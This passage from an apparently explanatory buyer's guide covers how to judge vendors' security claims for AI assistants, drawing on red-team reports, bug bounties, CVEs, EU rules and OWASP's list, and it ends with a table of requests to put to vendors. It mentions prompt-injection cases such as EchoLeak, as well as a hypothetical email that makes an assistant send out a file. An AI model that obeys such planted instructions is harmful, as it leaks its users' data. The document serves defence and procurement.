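Reporting has improved since then. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains the scheme Microsoft uses to describe attackers and their targets, and includes case studies of attacks on complete systems. It came out in January 2025, the month Aim found EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, so a vendor with an experienced red team can still sell a product with such a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates along with the number of attempts, and Trail of Bits has described how it attacked the Comet browser. Testing can also now lead a vendor to shelve a model, as OpenAI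 did in September 2026.

An attack success rate gives only the result, though, so the buyer still has to ask how much the testing cost and what the vendor changed afterwards. Many tests are also still too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers still concentrate on technical flaws in models, and that they should ask whether the proposed solution as a whole is suitable and robust. For a mail assistant, that includes asking whether it needs permission to send mail at all.

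### Bug bounties and the CVE catalogue

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws. It can be good evidence, because the participants attack the product customers use, adapt their attacks as they go and continue after each update. But each programme pays only for the kinds of flaws its rules cover. Google's programme excludes prompt injections, so a lack of paid reports about them is not evidence of how well its assistants resist them.

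The size of the reward matters too. Suppose a vendor offers $10,000 for an email that makes its assistant send out a file, and finding one would take a skilled person ten weeks at $4,000 a week. Few people will do $40,000 worth of work for a $10,000 reward, so an unclaimed reward shows only that nobody found the search worthwhile. A thief who expects to steal something worth $500,000 would still profit from it. Microsoft's payment of $48,000 for ChatMate is more encouraging, because a reward of that size can pay for serious work.

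A buyer should also find out whether researchers may publish a flaw a fixed time after reporting it. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to reported weaknesses were mostly muted. In one of the rare exceptions, researchers had made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI changed the product only after the researchers published their findings, which they did 90 days after telling the company.

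The CVE catalogue is a weaker guide for these products than for ordinary software. A vendor that fixes an assistant on its own servers may see no reason to request an entry, although Microsoft requested one for EchoLeak. Entries can be missing even for software that customers install themselves, as with the coding agents that Aonan Guan attacked.

Prompt injection also fits the CVE catalogue badly. Each entry describes a particular flaw in a particular product, such as an address list that allowed a leak through Bing. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text isn't such a flaw, and no patch removes it. A vendor with no entries may therefore have a secure product or may not register its flaws. Counting entries would penalise the vendors that disclose most, so a buyer should instead ask for the vendor's own list of reports and repairs.

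### Which rules are about product security

Politicians and vendors use the term "AI security" for several different problems. In the table, product security means protecting customers when an outsider attacks the product they use.

| Rule or guidance | Date | Main subject | Relevance to product security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 if built into regulated products | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Direct, but only for listed uses such as hiring |
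| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Large-scale harm and theft of the model | Indirect |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Since 2 August 2026 | Labels for chatbots and generated content | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Direct, but only after an attack |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design and repairs | Direct for covered products |
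| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | Audits | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| OWASP's list | August 2026 | Ten risks in language-model applications | Direct, but voluntary |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closest to covering prompt injection, because they include protecting against inputs designed to make a model err. They would cover David C's example of a tool that scores job applicants, but normally wouldn't cover an ordinary mail assistant. The EU has postponed these duties, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so a vendor can't yet offer compliance with them as a legal guarantee.

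The makers of the most advanced models have separate duties, which include adversarial testing and protecting the model itself. Their voluntary code of practice calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Measures such as multi-factor authentication are meant to prevent models from being stolen, or released or accessed without authorisation. Even if they succeed, an assistant built on the model could still leak its user's mail.

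The European Commission chose the same subject when it first used its new powers. Its AI Office sent formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She did not mention prompt injection. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

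Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that the EU's requests for information come before any formal investigation. A request is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing, and a company that has answered one hasn't thereby proved that its product is secure. The answers may still be more reliable than marketing, because companies can be fined for giving misleading information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers go to the Commission rather than to customers, but a buyer can ask the vendor to share what it said about outside evaluators and monitoring.

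Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If the auditors examine only a developer's plans for preventing catastrophes, readers will learn little from their reports about whether a calendar invitation can hijack an assistant.

### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which includes most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. For an exploited flaw, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes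 the reporting portal, which passes the reports to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Some assistants fall outside the Act. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, software that people use only through a browser is not itself a covered product. But a product does include the remote processing it needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. A chatbot's website could therefore be exempt while its phone app and the app's servers are covered. A buyer should ask the vendor which versions it treats as covered.

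According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a newly discovered flaw also doesn't have to be reported if there is no sign that anyone has maliciously exploited it. The Copilot leaks were researchers' demonstrations with no confirmed theft, so the rule on exploited flaws would probably not have applied to them. The deadline runs from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that an attack occurred, and a manufacturer with poor logs may never be. Few reports under the Act could therefore mean either few attacks or little monitoring.

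The rule on severe incidents covers more of the industry's recent security problems. One example of such an incident is an attacker compromising the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates, which resembles the October attack on LiteLLM.

The main duties, which apply from December 2027, should be more useful to buyers. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, ship them with secure default settings, keep a risk assessment up to date and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Nobody yet knows how regulators will apply "secure by default" to an assistant that reads mail from strangers. Regulators could reasonably ask why a manufacturer switches on both web access and mailbox access for every new user.

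### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's list has no legal force, but its advice addresses the buyer's problem more directly than most of these laws do. The list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving a product more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It was sixth in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

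For prompt injection, OWASP gives the same advice as David C, which is to assume that an attacker will eventually hijack the model and to limit the damage. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity points out that the experts' votes and the recorded incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. His company sells security for agents and supports the project, but the evidence on structural defences leads to the same conclusion.

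The OWASP Top 10 includes some risks that don't require an outside attacker, such as misinformation from a model's ordinary errors. A vendor that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may only have written a paragraph under each heading, so a buyer should ask what limits the vendor has put on the product's tools and permissions.

### What to ask a vendor for

The requests below start with those a vendor can meet without outside help, since a small vendor may not be able to afford an independent test. It can still state a limit and demonstrate it, and the buyer can connect less data to the product until there is better evidence.

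| | Request | Answer that should satisfy | Answer that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name something an outsider's text cannot make the product do, and the settings this depends on. | "With web access off, no email can make it contact an address outside your company." | "We protect against prompt injection." |
| 2 | Show what enforces that limit if the model obeys the attacker. | A demonstration on a test account in which ordinary software blocks the action | "Our model has learned to refuse." |
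| 3 | List the flaws people have reported to you, with or without a CVE number. | Dates of each report and repair, including flaws that are still open | "We have no CVEs." |
| 4 | Give us the full report of your latest outside test. | A report that names the tester and version, and gives the attacker's access, number of tries, cost and successes | A SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate or a one-page summary |
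| 5 | List all the outside tests you commissioned in the past two years. | A complete list, with a reason for each report you can't see | "We share selected results." |
| 6 | Let a tester of our choice attack a test account and publish the findings. | Written permission, with a fixed delay for repairs, such as 90 days | Permission that lets the vendor veto publication |
| 7 | Tell us what you retest when you change the model or add a tool. | Adaptive test results for the current version, and notice before the next change | The model maker's results, or results for last year's model |
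| 8 | Tell us promptly if someone attacks our data through the product. | A deadline in the contract, and logs that we can read ourselves | "We comply with all applicable laws." |
| 9 | Put the limit from the first request in the contract. | A warranty, or a right to leave with a refund if the claim proves false | The sales team's assurance, with an "as is" clause in the contract |
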